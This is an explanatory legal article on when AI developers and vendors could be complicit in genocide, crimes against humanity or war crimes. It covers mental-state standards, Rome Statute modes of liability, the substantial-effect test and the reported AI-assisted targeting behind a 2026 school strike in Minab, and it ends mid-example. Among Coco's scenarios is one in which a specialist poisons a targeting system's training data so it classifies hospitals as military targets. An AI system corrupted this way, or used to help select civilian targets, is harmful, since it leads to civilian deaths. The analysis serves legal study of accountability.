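# Complicity of AI developers in mass atrocities: the mental and causal standards

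## What is complicity in an atrocity crime?

The law of complicity makes a person criminally responsible for helping or encouraging a crime that somebody else commits. It deals with the question of who at a company is responsible when an army commits crimes with the help of the company's AI model. International courts have applied it mostly to politicians and soldiers. The main exception, according to *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law* (Aksenova, 2021), is the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War.

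On 3 December 2025 the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes, issued a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate by digital means. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Prosecutor recognises in the policy that AI could facilitate such crimes and that autonomous systems complicate the question of responsibility. *Contemporary accomplices* (October 2026), a blog post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discusses whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes.

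### The three crimes

Atrocity crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Their usual definitions come from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the ICC (consolidated text in International Criminal Court, 2021).

Genocide is any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or part of one, because it is that group. The acts are killing members, seriously harming them in body or mind, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within the group, and forcibly moving its children to another group. The intent distinguishes genocide from other crimes, and the number of deaths need not be large. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, stress that the perpetrator must intend to destroy the group physically or biologically,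 so forced assimilation falls outside the definition.

Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture, deportation, imprisonment and persecution, when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and the perpetrator knows of that attack. An "attack" is a course of conduct and need not involve an army, so the crime can happen in peacetime. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an intelligence officer oversees the building of an AI surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses the flags to round them up.

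War crimes are serious violations of the laws of war committed in connection with an armed conflict. The Statute lists 59 of them, including deliberately attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly out of proportion to the expected military gain. Many civilian deaths in war fit neither description, so an army can rely heavily on AI and kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime.

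### Principals and accomplices

An accomplice is criminally responsible for helping or encouraging the person who commits the crime, known as the principal. The most common form of complicity is aiding and abetting, which means giving practical help, encouragement or moral support with the mental state the law requires. Coco writes that, under the case law of the international tribunals, an accomplice needs no prior agreement with the principal and may act far from the crime in both place and time, so a developer's distance from the battlefield is not a defence in itself.

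Every offence consists of conduct (*actus reus*) and a mental state (*mens rea*). To prove complicity, the prosecutor has to establish both elements of the principal's crime and both elements of the accomplice's part in it. The accomplice must have given help that had some effect on the crime, and must have had a guilty mind while giving it. The accomplice's mental state need not match the principal's. In genocide, for instance, an aider who is aware that the principal means to destroy a group can be guilty without sharing that aim.

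An accomplice's guilt depends on someone else's crime. An AI system cannot commit that crime under the Statute, which applies only to human beings. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe an operator who approves a list of supposedly military computer networks without time to check it. The system has included a civilian network, which the operator then attacks. The operator probably committed no war crime, because they neither intended nor foresaw an attack on a civilian network. The software's maker may then have nobody to be complicit with. This is why killings by mistake, a possibility people have raised about the strike at Minab in Iran, are a separate problem.

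### The ladder of mental states

Most arguments about complicity concern the accomplice's mental state. Suppose an army unit rents a software firm's system for ranking houses as bombing targets. The licence expires on Friday, and a sales manager at the firm renews it. On Saturday the unit bombs houses that its officers know contain only families. The sales manager's conduct is the same in every version of this example below.

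- She acts with purpose if she renews the licence in order that the unit can bomb the families.
- She acts with knowledge if she cares only about her commission, but an officer has shown her Saturday's list and she is practically certain what will happen.
- She acts with *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law, if nobody has shown her a list but she has read that the unit bombed family homes last month, thinks it may well do so again, and accepts that as part of the deal.
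- She is reckless if she sees the same serious risk and has no good reason to run it, yet goes ahead, trusting that this time it will turn out all right.
- She is negligent if the risk never crosses her mind, though a careful person in her job would have read the reports and seen it.

Recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, in the middle of the ladder, are hard to separate. The ICRC's commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Coco quotes, defines recklessness as the attitude of someone who "accepts the possibility of it happening". That is very nearly *dolus eventualis*. Some national systems count *dolus eventualis* as a kind of intent, so the court's choice of label can decide the case.

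International law generally requires one of the two most culpable mental states. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, a person must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Awareness that it might occur is not enough, and Coco reads the ICC's decisions as requiring a high degree of certainty.

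There are exceptions with lower mental standards. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. Under the Statute's rules, negligence about a child's age is enough for the crime of conscripting children under fifteen. But negligence is generally not enough, so a firm whose staff tested a targeting system carelessly may fall outside international criminal law.

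Wilful blindness is harder to place on the ladder. It means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one strongly suspects. For example, the sales manager suspects that the unit is bombing families, but when a colleague offers to forward the strike reports, she tells him not to, so that she can later say she never knew. Without that prior suspicion, failing to ask is only negligence. English and American courts have long treated wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. The Rome Statute does not use the term, and defines knowledge as awareness. Its closest wording is in Article 28, which covers civilian superiors who "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that their subordinates were committing crimes.

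### Two bodies of law

The standard for complicity depends on which law applies. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone applied customary international law, the unwritten law that judges draw from the general practice of states. The ICC must apply the Rome Statute. The atrocity crimes are older than the Statute and exist apart from it, and many states have written them into their own codes. As Wilmshurst and colleagues point out, those states can prosecute whether or not they have joined the ICC.

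An accomplice's guilt can depend on which law applies. Tribunals applying customary international law settled on requiring knowledge that the help assists a crime. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires the accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and lawyers still dispute what that phrase means. The sales manager who has seen Saturday's list and wants only her commission looks guilty under customary law, but at the International Criminal Court her lawyers could argue that she lacked the required purpose. National laws also vary. In the United Kingdom, someone who intends to assist a crime can be an accomplice even if they are indifferent to whether it happens.

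The Statute sorts the ways of taking part in a crime under separate headings, which lawyers call modes of liability.

| Provision | What the person does | Mental state | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(3)(a), perpetration | Commits the crime alone, jointly or through another person | Intent and knowledge, plus any special intent the crime requires | A general uses a targeting system to strike a hospital on purpose |
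| Article 25(3)(b), ordering, soliciting or inducing | Gets someone else to commit or attempt the crime | Intent and knowledge | An engineer tunes a social media feed to push users into attacking a minority |
| Article 25(3)(c), aiding and abetting | Helps with the crime or its attempt, including by providing the means | Purpose of facilitating the crime | A vendor supplies software so that a unit can bomb civilians |
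| Article 25(3)(d), common-purpose contribution | Contributes in any other way to a crime by a group with a common purpose | Intentional contribution, with either the aim of furthering the group's criminal activity or knowledge that the group intends the crime | A supplier maintains a system for a client it knows to be planning crimes |
| Article 28, military commander | Fails to prevent, stop or report crimes by forces under effective control | Knew or should have known | A colonel ignores signs that his officers are approving strikes on families |
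| Article 28, civilian superior | Fails in the same way with subordinates, in activities within the superior's responsibility and control | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | A chief executive ignores evidence that her engineers are helping to pick out civilians |

A supplier's staff will usually face the greatest legal risk under Article 25(3)(c) and (d). Joint perpetration also requires a shared plan and an essential contribution, meaning one without which the crime would not have happened. Coco gives a hypothetical example in which a data analyst hides a targeting system's false alarms, a software engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorises the strike, all three deliberately acting together.

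Article 28 has limited reach over companies because a chief executive is the superior of her own employees, not of her customer's soldiers. Still, civilians have been convicted as superiors. The Rwanda tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a manager of the radio station RTLM, because he failed to stop the station's staff from inciting genocide. Wilmshurst and colleagues think the heads of digital companies could be liable in the same way for their own subordinates' crimes.

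### From the developer to the soldier

"The company" is often several companies. A model developer trains the model, decides what it should refuse to do and writes the terms of use. A cloud host rents out the computers that run the model and store the customer's data. A system integrator, typically a defence contractor, connects the model to drone video, intercepted calls and maps, and turns it into a product. That product may be a decision-support system, which is software that helps soldiers find, rank or check targets while a person makes the formal decision. The military user then supplies the data, sets the thresholds and decides whether to fire. One firm can have several of these roles. The term "AI provider" covers both a firm that develops a system and one that only sells access to it.

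In this chain, the developer knows best how the model fails, the integrator knows what the product is for, and often only the soldiers know who is in the house. Coco uses the phrase "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of attributing a crime to one person when so many are involved. Wilmshurst and colleagues expect digital systems to lengthen the chain of causes but also to leave a retrievable record of what each person did, which would help prosecutors.

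Developers have already tried to control how their models are used. *Code of War*, an April 2026 commentary by Bechrakis, recounts how the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted the model for all lawful uses, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge blocked the label on 26 March 2026. OpenAI, which had dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024, agreed its own terms for classified defence work. Bechrakis also cites reports that Claude supported operations linked to Iran and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

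AI differs from older military goods, for the purposes of complicity, because the developer can keep control of it after delivery. A rifle maker's help ends when the rifles are delivered, but a firm that serves a model over a network can keep updating it, restrict it or cut it off. Its help therefore lasts as long as the service does, and what its staff learn in the second year of a contract bears on their guilt for what happens in the third. This argument is weaker where the model runs on a classified network that the developer cannot see into.

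### Criminal, civil and soft-law responsibility

Criminal liability exposes a person to prosecution and prison. The ICC can try only human beings, so the accused there would be an executive, an engineer or a sales manager. France proposed in 1998 that the Statute also cover companies, but the negotiating states declined. Aksenova explains that this was partly because many of them had no corporate criminal liability at home. Some national systems let prosecutors charge the company itself.

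In a civil case, the victims sue, usually for money, and the company is the obvious defendant. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the concepts overlap because American judges hearing such suits have sometimes taken their definition of aiding and abetting from international criminal law.

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm to human rights connected with its business. Its main source is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are soft law, meaning that governments and companies have accepted them but no court enforces them directly. Some legislatures have begun to turn parts of them into binding duties. Due diligence requires a company to pay far more attention than criminal law does. The sales manager who never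 thought to read the reports about her customer is not an accomplice under international law, but her firm failed at due diligence if it let her renew the licence without any check on the unit.

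## Can there be complicity if the AI-assisted killing was a mistake?

A company's staff can be accomplices only if somebody commits a crime, though the company can fail at due diligence even if its customer commits none. In the example of the sales manager, the officers knew that the houses contained only families. If the software had instead marked the houses as barracks and the officers had honestly believed it, there might be no crime for her to be complicit in, even though the same people would have died and she would have given the same help.

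A court may try an accomplice even when nobody has identified the principal, as the Rwanda tribunal accepted in its 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor. But the prosecutor must still prove the principal's mental state, so an engineer's lawyers can argue that the soldiers were wrong about the target. That argument is easier to make when the software is bad, so the maker of a faulty targeting system could be harder to convict than the maker of an accurate one.

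### When a mistake is still a war crime

In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The crew trusted the icon, although other data contradicted it (a fighter is about half the airliner's size). Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion automation bias. US investigators called the shooting a tragic and regrettable accident.

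Under the laws of war, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An army that skips the checks breaks those laws, and its state is responsible for the breach. Convicting an individual of a war crime requires more than such a breach. The Rome Statute criminalises "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required mental state. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to believe that a defendant made an absurd one.

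Crootof thinks this high bar is right. She writes that nobody should be criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully. But she also calls the result a loophole, because neither international nor domestic law gives the victims of an accident a remedy.

The loophole is narrower under customary law, where recklessness can be enough. A reckless officer is not honestly mistaken in the full sense, because he suspects that the building may be a school and fires anyway. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a researcher on military technology, writes that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

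### Does a known error rate amount to intent?

Every targeting system makes errors, and armies and suppliers often know roughly how many. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who relies on such a system intends its errors.

Suppose an army uses software to find houses where enemy fighters live, and the army's tests show that one in ten of the flagged houses contains only civilians. If it bombs 100 flagged houses, it should expect to hit about ten civilian homes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software is right about all 100 houses is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The commander who orders the campaign is therefore practically certain that it will destroy civilian homes, even though an officer who approves a single strike has a 90% chance of being right about that house.

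The commander's near certainty seems to count as intent under Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Coco reports that some scholars would apply the article this way to AI, for instance when an army trains a system in one environment and deploys it in another where it predictably fails.

There are two good reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and the army aimed each bomb at a house it believed to contain fighters. Knowing that some of the 100 houses were misidentified is different from knowing that a particular one was. Second, the argument is too broad, because any army fighting a long war knows that it will sometimes kill civilians by mistake. If human analysts would have been wrong about 15 houses out of 100, then the commander spared five homes by using the software, and it would be odd to convict him for the other ten.

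The error rate matters more as evidence of what the commander was willing to accept. Suppose an hour of fresh drone video for each house would have cut the errors from ten to two, and he skipped it to keep up the pace of bombing. He would then have run a serious risk to civilians for no good reason, which is recklessness. Bo reasons similarly about gross failures to verify. A court applying customary law could convict him on that basis. At the ICC, the prosecutor would still have to establish something near certainty from a one-in-ten risk for each house.

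Real error rates are harder to interpret than the invented one. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on the Maven system that the US military uses for targeting. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data are old, and they measure how well the system recognised objects, not how often strikes hit civilians after people had reviewed the targets. A supplier who has seen such figures knows its product is unreliable in bad weather, but may still not know that any customer has committed a crime.

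### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab while about 260 pupils were there. The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards base next to it, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. Bo cites an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat that identified the missile as an American Tomahawk.

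Reports agree that around 120 children died but differ on the total. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead. Other outlets reported at least 175, which Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* attributes to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. By July, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) put the total at 157 or more, including 26 staff. The higher totals date from the first weeks, so later counts may have corrected them.

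**Maven and Claude.** The Maven Smart System is decision-support software made by Palantir. According to a Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed how to attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude, along with other AI tools, to generate targets and rank them by importance. Woodcock and Dorsey write that Maven also included xAI's model Grok.

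*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. The first day's rate works out at one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to check each one, because many teams work at once and analysts had put some targets on file years before. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The matching numbers do not prove that these were the targets the military struck.

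Most reports blame the Iran school strike on old data and human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which relies on unnamed sources, says the early speculation about AI was wrong. Bo, drawing on the *New York Times*, thinks Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause. The Decoder relays a *Los Angeles Times* account of the investigation that describes two central failures. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note was missed, and computer systems did not exchange data.

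Woodcock and Dorsey describe a longer history of neglect. They cite reports that Defense Intelligence Agency staff knew that parts of the target database relevant to Minab were out of date. A former analyst at the agency said in a television documentary that its rules required a fresh check of each developed target every three to five years. He said analysts routinely warned that this was not happening, but their superiors accepted the lapse.

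Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turns old database entries into strikes faster than before and leaves people less time to notice that an entry is wrong. They do not claim that AI mistook the school for a barracks. Their argument is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but it remains a hypothesis for Minab because no public evidence shows that Claude, or any other model, handled this target. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, but such systems could still contribute to a mistaken strike if someone had programmed them to use a stale database.

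In a June interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said of the military's use of Claude that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objects that a company that does not know how the military used its model cannot know whether a human really made the decision. Amodei's statement that Anthropic does not know exactly how its models were used would help the company's staff in a criminal case, since it suggests that they lacked knowledge of this strike, but it weakens his claim that the use complied with Anthropic's policies.

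US officials deny that they meant to hit the school. Asked about the strike in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment on whether AI had a role. An official told Michigan Public that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault. In July members of Congress demanded the findings of the full investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by mid-September.

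On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, states that the mission accepted that the Americans had not updated their information about the school or confirmed that the building was a military objective. The mission called this "more than mere negligence". It considered the US reckless because it had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that the attackers did not properly direct at a military target.

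If a court agreed, Minab would be a mistake with a guilty principal, and a supplier could not escape liability just because nobody meant to kill children. But a criminal court would need more than the mission has provided. The mission's standard, "reasonable grounds", is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission also attributed awareness of the risk to "the US", and a state's knowledge is spread across thousands of people. A prosecutor has to find one person who both took part in the attack and knew of the risk, and the analyst who knew the database was out of date was probably not the officer who approved the target.

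Bo is more confident. She thinks the failures were so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk, though she wrote in March from early press reports. Woodcock and Dorsey ask, in part, whether commanders "should have known" that old data could lead them to attack a school, which is a test for negligence. Negligence may show that the US broke the laws of war, but it would not make an officer guilty of attacking civilians.

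Even the conviction of an American officer would not settle whether Anthropic's staff were complicit. A prosecutor would also have to show that Claude helped with this particular strike and that the staff had the mental state required of an accomplice, and neither has been shown.

### Could the programmer be the principal?

If the soldiers were honestly mistaken, a prosecutor might look for a principal among the people who built or altered the system. Coco opens his article with four scenarios that help show when this would work.

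In the first case, a state's cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it classifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets. The enemy's army, which suspects nothing, uses the system and bombs them. The specialist intended this because civilian deaths would weaken international support for the enemy. The specialist is guilty even though the people who launched the attack are innocent, because Article 25(3)(a) covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, even if that other person is not criminally responsible. An engineer at a defence contractor who hid a rule in the software to mark hospitals as barracks would be in the same position. A colleague who knowingly helped her could be her accomplice.

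The other three scenarios are less useful against a programmer when the soldiers are innocent:

- A general uses an autonomous weapon in a city although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. It destroys a school. He is the obvious suspect, and the question is whether recklessness is enough to convict him.
- A software engineer at an intelligence agency designs a social media algorithm to spread incitement against a minority, knowing that persecution will get worse. The rioters who attack the minority are guilty themselves, so there is no need to make the engineer the principal.
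- The intelligence officer with the ethnic profiling system is in a similar position, because the officials who act on its flags know whom they are detaining and why.

Most developers of targeting software resemble none of these people. They want the product to hit the right targets and would be embarrassed when it did not. If a developer releases the software knowing that one in ten houses it flags is wrongly flagged, the argument about error rates applies to her as it does to the commander, but less directly, because the army chooses the houses and decides how much checking to do. It is hard to see how she could have directed an attack at civilians if the commander did not.

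Sometimes, then, nobody is guilty. Coco borrows the term "hard AI crime" from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch for cases where an AI system causes harm that cannot be traced to any person's wrongful act. Some writers have suggested punishing the AI itself in such cases, but Coco sides with the majority, who reject the idea. He argues that a system without intentions cannot have a guilty mind, and that it is unclear what punishing it would involve.

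### AI systems as "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose a way to fill the gap without a new treaty. They argue that judges should build on command responsibility, the liability of commanders under Article 28, by treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it. A colonel who knew or should have known that his targeting system was selecting shelters as targets, and did nothing, would be liable much as if a lieutenant had been selecting them.

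Scharf and Bazzy's proposal matters to companies because it would let courts treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, as well as military officers. A developer could then be guilty even without a human principal, and if judges applied the test for military commanders, she could be guilty through negligence. Scharf and Bazzy also propose the category of "digital co-perpetrator" for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. They prefer both ideas to strict liability, under which a person would be guilty without fault.

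The proposal has a good rationale. Scharf and Bazzy point out that a human who formally approves each target may have little real control, especially when he is short of time and the interface encourages him to agree. Convicting only that person, or nobody, would ignore the people who designed the arrangement.

As a reading of existing law, however, treating software as a "digital subordinate" has serious problems. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite Guido Acquaviva's objection that Article 28 concerns human beings and is hard to apply to what an autonomous weapon does. The article makes superiors responsible for crimes their subordinates have committed. If software cannot form intent, it has committed no crime, and calling it a subordinate does not solve that problem. Article 22 of the Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and "digital subordinate"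 is plainly an analogy.

The effective control that Article 28 requires is also difficult to establish. A firm that runs a model on its own servers and can switch it off might come close, but according to Amodei, Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude in Iran. The idea of a digital co-perpetrator is weak because joint perpetrators share a plan, and a machine cannot agree to one. Without that label, the theory amounts to liability for knowingly running a risk, a form of recklessness that the Statute's general rule excludes.

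States could still write such a rule into a treaty or their own criminal codes, where these objections would be much weaker. Crootof would rather keep the current threshold for war crimes and create a separate way to compensate civilians for accidents in war. She notes that American military contractors are currently indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defective systems.

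## How much must the help contribute to the crime?

A supplier is not an accomplice merely because the soldiers it supplied committed a crime. In the example of the unit that knowingly bombs families, the software firm ranked the houses, but other companies sold the unit fuel, boots and coffee, and each of them made the bombing a little easier. Customary international law requires the help to have had a substantial effect on the crime, which means that it must have made a real difference. The phrase "substantial effect" does not appear in the Rome Statute, and ICC judges have disagreed about whether the requirement applies at their court.

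### Where the test comes from

The Yugoslavia tribunal set out the test in ICTY (1997), its judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who took part in beatings at the Omarska prison camp. The judges noted that courts after the Second World War had punished many kinds of helper without saying how much help was enough. They borrowed the words "directly and substantially" from a draft code by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They took "substantially" to mean that the help must actually affect the commission of the crime.

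One of the post-war cases the Tadić judges relied on is closer to targeting software than any arms deal is. A Nazi party administrator gave the authorities lists of names and reported young Frenchmen who refused to join the German army. The authorities arrested the young men, drafted them by force and deported their families. A French court sentenced the administrator to five years in prison. The Tadić judges thought it clear that people who supplied such lists had a substantial effect on the crimes, even though their acts were far removed from the result.

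In 1998, the judges who tried Anto Furundžija, a commander who kept questioning a prisoner while another soldier raped her, defined the help required for complicity as "practical assistance, encouragement, or moral support" with "a substantial effect on the perpetration of the crime". They left out the word "directly". *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) quotes their definition. Marginal participation is not enough. Appeal judges were still using almost the same words in 2015.

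A court applying this definition first identifies what the accused did to help or encourage the crime, then decides whether that made a real difference. Failing to act counts as help only if the accused had a legal duty to act and the means to do so. This rule seems unlikely to protect an AI company that runs the model itself and argues that it merely failed to cut off a murderous customer, because the company acts each time it answers the customer's queries.

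### What the prosecutor need not prove

Judges have repeatedly rejected the defence that the crime would have happened anyway, as the extracts in Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator aided, abetted or otherwise assisted in the commission or attempt* show. In the 2004 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the judges held that the prosecutor need not prove that the help caused the crime or was a condition for it. In the 2013 appeal judgment of Grégoire Ndahimana, a Rwandan mayor, the judges held that his support for the killers at Nyange church did not have to be necessary. He had argued that it was unnecessary because the killers had already made up their minds.

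Coco explains that nobody can be guilty of instigating a crime, meaning urging someone to commit it, if that person was already fully resolved to act. A supplier has no such defence, because someone determined to kill can still use a weapon.

An Alabama case from 1894, which Hajdin cites, shows why courts take this view. The Skelton brothers were on their way to kill a man, and somebody sent him a warning by telegram. A judge named John Tally had the telegram held back. The brothers might have caught the man even if he had read it, but the court found Tally complicit in the murder because he had taken away the victim's chance to escape.

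The helper can be far from the scene and have no agreement with the perpetrator. The perpetrator also need not know about the help, according to the 2016 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. So an engineer can be an accomplice to soldiers' crimes even if the soldiers have never heard of her.

The help can come before, during or after the crime, but the trial judges in the case against Vidoje Blagojević, a Bosnian Serb officer, held that help given afterwards counts only if the helper had agreed to it beforehand. An engineer who deletes the record of an unlawful strike is therefore an accomplice to the strike if she had promised in advance to delete it. If she first hears of the strike the next morning, she may be guilty of another offence, such as destroying evidence.

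### Help that was enough, and help that was not

Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, supported rebels who attacked civilians in Sierra Leone's civil war. In 2013 the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld his conviction and 50-year sentence. Just Security, a law and policy website, lists his support as arms, ammunition, personnel, operational assistance and encouragement.

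The Taylor judges also surveyed the kinds of help that earlier courts had accepted as substantial. Hajdin's summary of their list includes supplying fuel, standing guard, driving killers to the scene, drafting laws and burying bodies. It even includes the professional work of an accountant, an architect and a dentist. The entry most relevant to AI is identifying a victim as a member of the targeted group, because some surveillance software does this.

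Hajdin, drawing on a survey by the scholar Ines Peterson, counts only two cases at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals in which the defendant's conduct had too little effect on the crime to count as complicity. In one, prosecutors accused Vlatko Kupreškić of helping an attack on the Muslims of a Bosnian village by unloading weapons from his car. In the other, Vladimir Lazarević, a Yugoslav corps commander, had failed to make sure that crimes against Kosovo Albanians were investigated. In a somewhat similar finding in the Tadić judgment, the judges refused to infer that Tadić had taken part in a beating merely because he had followed the victim afterwards.

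Hajdin concludes that the threshold is so low that nearly any real help will meet it. He is probably right, but the count of cases that failed it is weak evidence, because prosecutors at the tribunals mostly charged leaders, commanders and people at the scene. They seldom tested the threshold on anyone as remote as a software vendor. Hajdin himself notes that in the case of Moinina Fofana, a militia leader, the Sierra Leone court found that supplying arms, ammunition and vehicles did not meet the threshold, even though the militia used them in its crimes.

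### Must the help be traced to particular crimes?

When a man hands a gun to a murderer, his help is clearly linked to one crime. But an army does thousands of things, and when a company sells it a product, nobody may know which of them the product affected.

The Taylor judges required the accused's help to have a substantial effect on each crime charged, but they allowed prosecutors to prove this through the organisation's plan, without linking each weapon to a particular killing. The prosecutor first shows that the crimes carried out a plan or policy of committing such crimes, and then that the accused helped with the plan. The judges then decide whether this help had a substantial effect on some or all of the crimes committed under the plan.

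Augustin Ngirabatware, a Rwandan minister, handed out weapons at roadblocks in 1994 and told the militiamen there to kill Tutsis. On appeal he argued that nobody had shown that any of these weapons were used to kill anyone. The judges held that the only reasonable inference was that the militiamen had used at least some of them. They based this on testimony about particular killings in the days that followed, in which witnesses named some of the killers and victims. Ngirabatware had also openly encouraged the killings, which a software vendor is unlikely to do.

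Hajdin would relax the link further and require only that the help raised the risk of the crime, even if the goods stayed in a warehouse. He cites a Dutch court that convicted a timber trader on roughly that basis. The Ngirabatware judges did not go that far, since they specifically found that the killers had used some of the weapons.

The approach in Taylor depends on a criminal plan. If a few officers bomb families on their own initiative, the prosecutor has to connect the vendor's help to those attacks. This may be easier with AI than with rifles, because a targeting system can record every house it proposed. Many armies fight lawfully while some of their units commit crimes. In such a case, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal once required that the help be specifically directed at the crimes.

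### If another vendor would have sold the same thing

Suppose the software firm's lawyers prove that a rival was ready to sell the unit an equally good system on the same day. The lawyers argue that the families would have died either way, so the firm's sale had no effect, let alone a substantial one.

The case law is mostly against the argument that someone else would have supplied the same help. If the prosecutor does not have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help, it should not matter whether it would have failed without this particular helper. The ICTY judges in Tadić looked back at the post-war cases and observed that the crimes would probably have happened differently "had not someone acted in the role that the accused in fact assumed". The word "someone" suggests that a court should imagine the crime without any ranking software, and not ask who else might have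 supplied it. The remark is only modest support, because it describes old cases and does not lay down a rule. But an American court hearing civil claims over apartheid also said that an accessory may be liable even if the crimes could have gone ahead with somebody else's assistance.

There is also a good reason in principle not to require that the crime would have been impossible without the help. If three vendors were each willing to supply the unit, the one that did could escape responsibility by arguing that either of the others would have done the same.

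Hajdin sets out a philosophical reply that the accomplice affects the crime that actually happened. If someone lends a murderer a gun, it does not matter that he could have strangled the victim instead, because that would have been a different crime. This works well for the gun but is less convincing when the rival's system would have picked the same houses, since the imagined crime is then almost identical to the real one. In that case, a better answer to the vendor would be the moral objection that it did not have to make the sale itself.

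The vendor's best authority is a passage in the Taylor appeal. The judges wrote, "Merely providing the means to commit a crime is not sufficient." They also said that where the crime is an isolated act, the fungibility of the means may show that the accused is not closely enough connected to it. Fungible goods are interchangeable, like kitchen knives or cash. A shop that sells a man one knife has little connection to his crime, because he could have bought a knife anywhere.

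The judges contrasted isolated crimes with those committed as part of a widespread and systematic attack on civilians. They did not explain why the difference matters, but a plausible reason is that a long campaign needs steady supplies, so a firm that provides a large share of them is important to it even if each item is ordinary. The passage might therefore protect a company whose general-purpose chatbot helped one soldier plan one murder. It would give much less protection to a company whose model was used throughout a campaign of unlawful bombing.

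Some vendors make a different argument based on replaceability. They say that selling saved lives because the army would otherwise have bought from a competitor with weaker safeguards. The legal philosopher John Gardner, whom Hajdin quotes on arms dealers, thinks a dealer can justify himself this way only if he deals in order to prevent the other sales. On his view, a vendor that sold for the money and considered the worse competitor only later, when defending itself in court, can't use this justification.

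### A worked example

An air force lawfully bombs enemy barracks but also has a secret policy of bombing the homes of enemy fighters' families. Its analysts can prepare ten targets a day, of which one is a family home. Then it buys a tool that prepares 100 targets a day. Its aircraft can strike only 40 a day, and one target in ten is still a family home, so it now bombs four family homes a day. In 30 days it bombs 120 of them, compared with the 30 it would have bombed without the tool.

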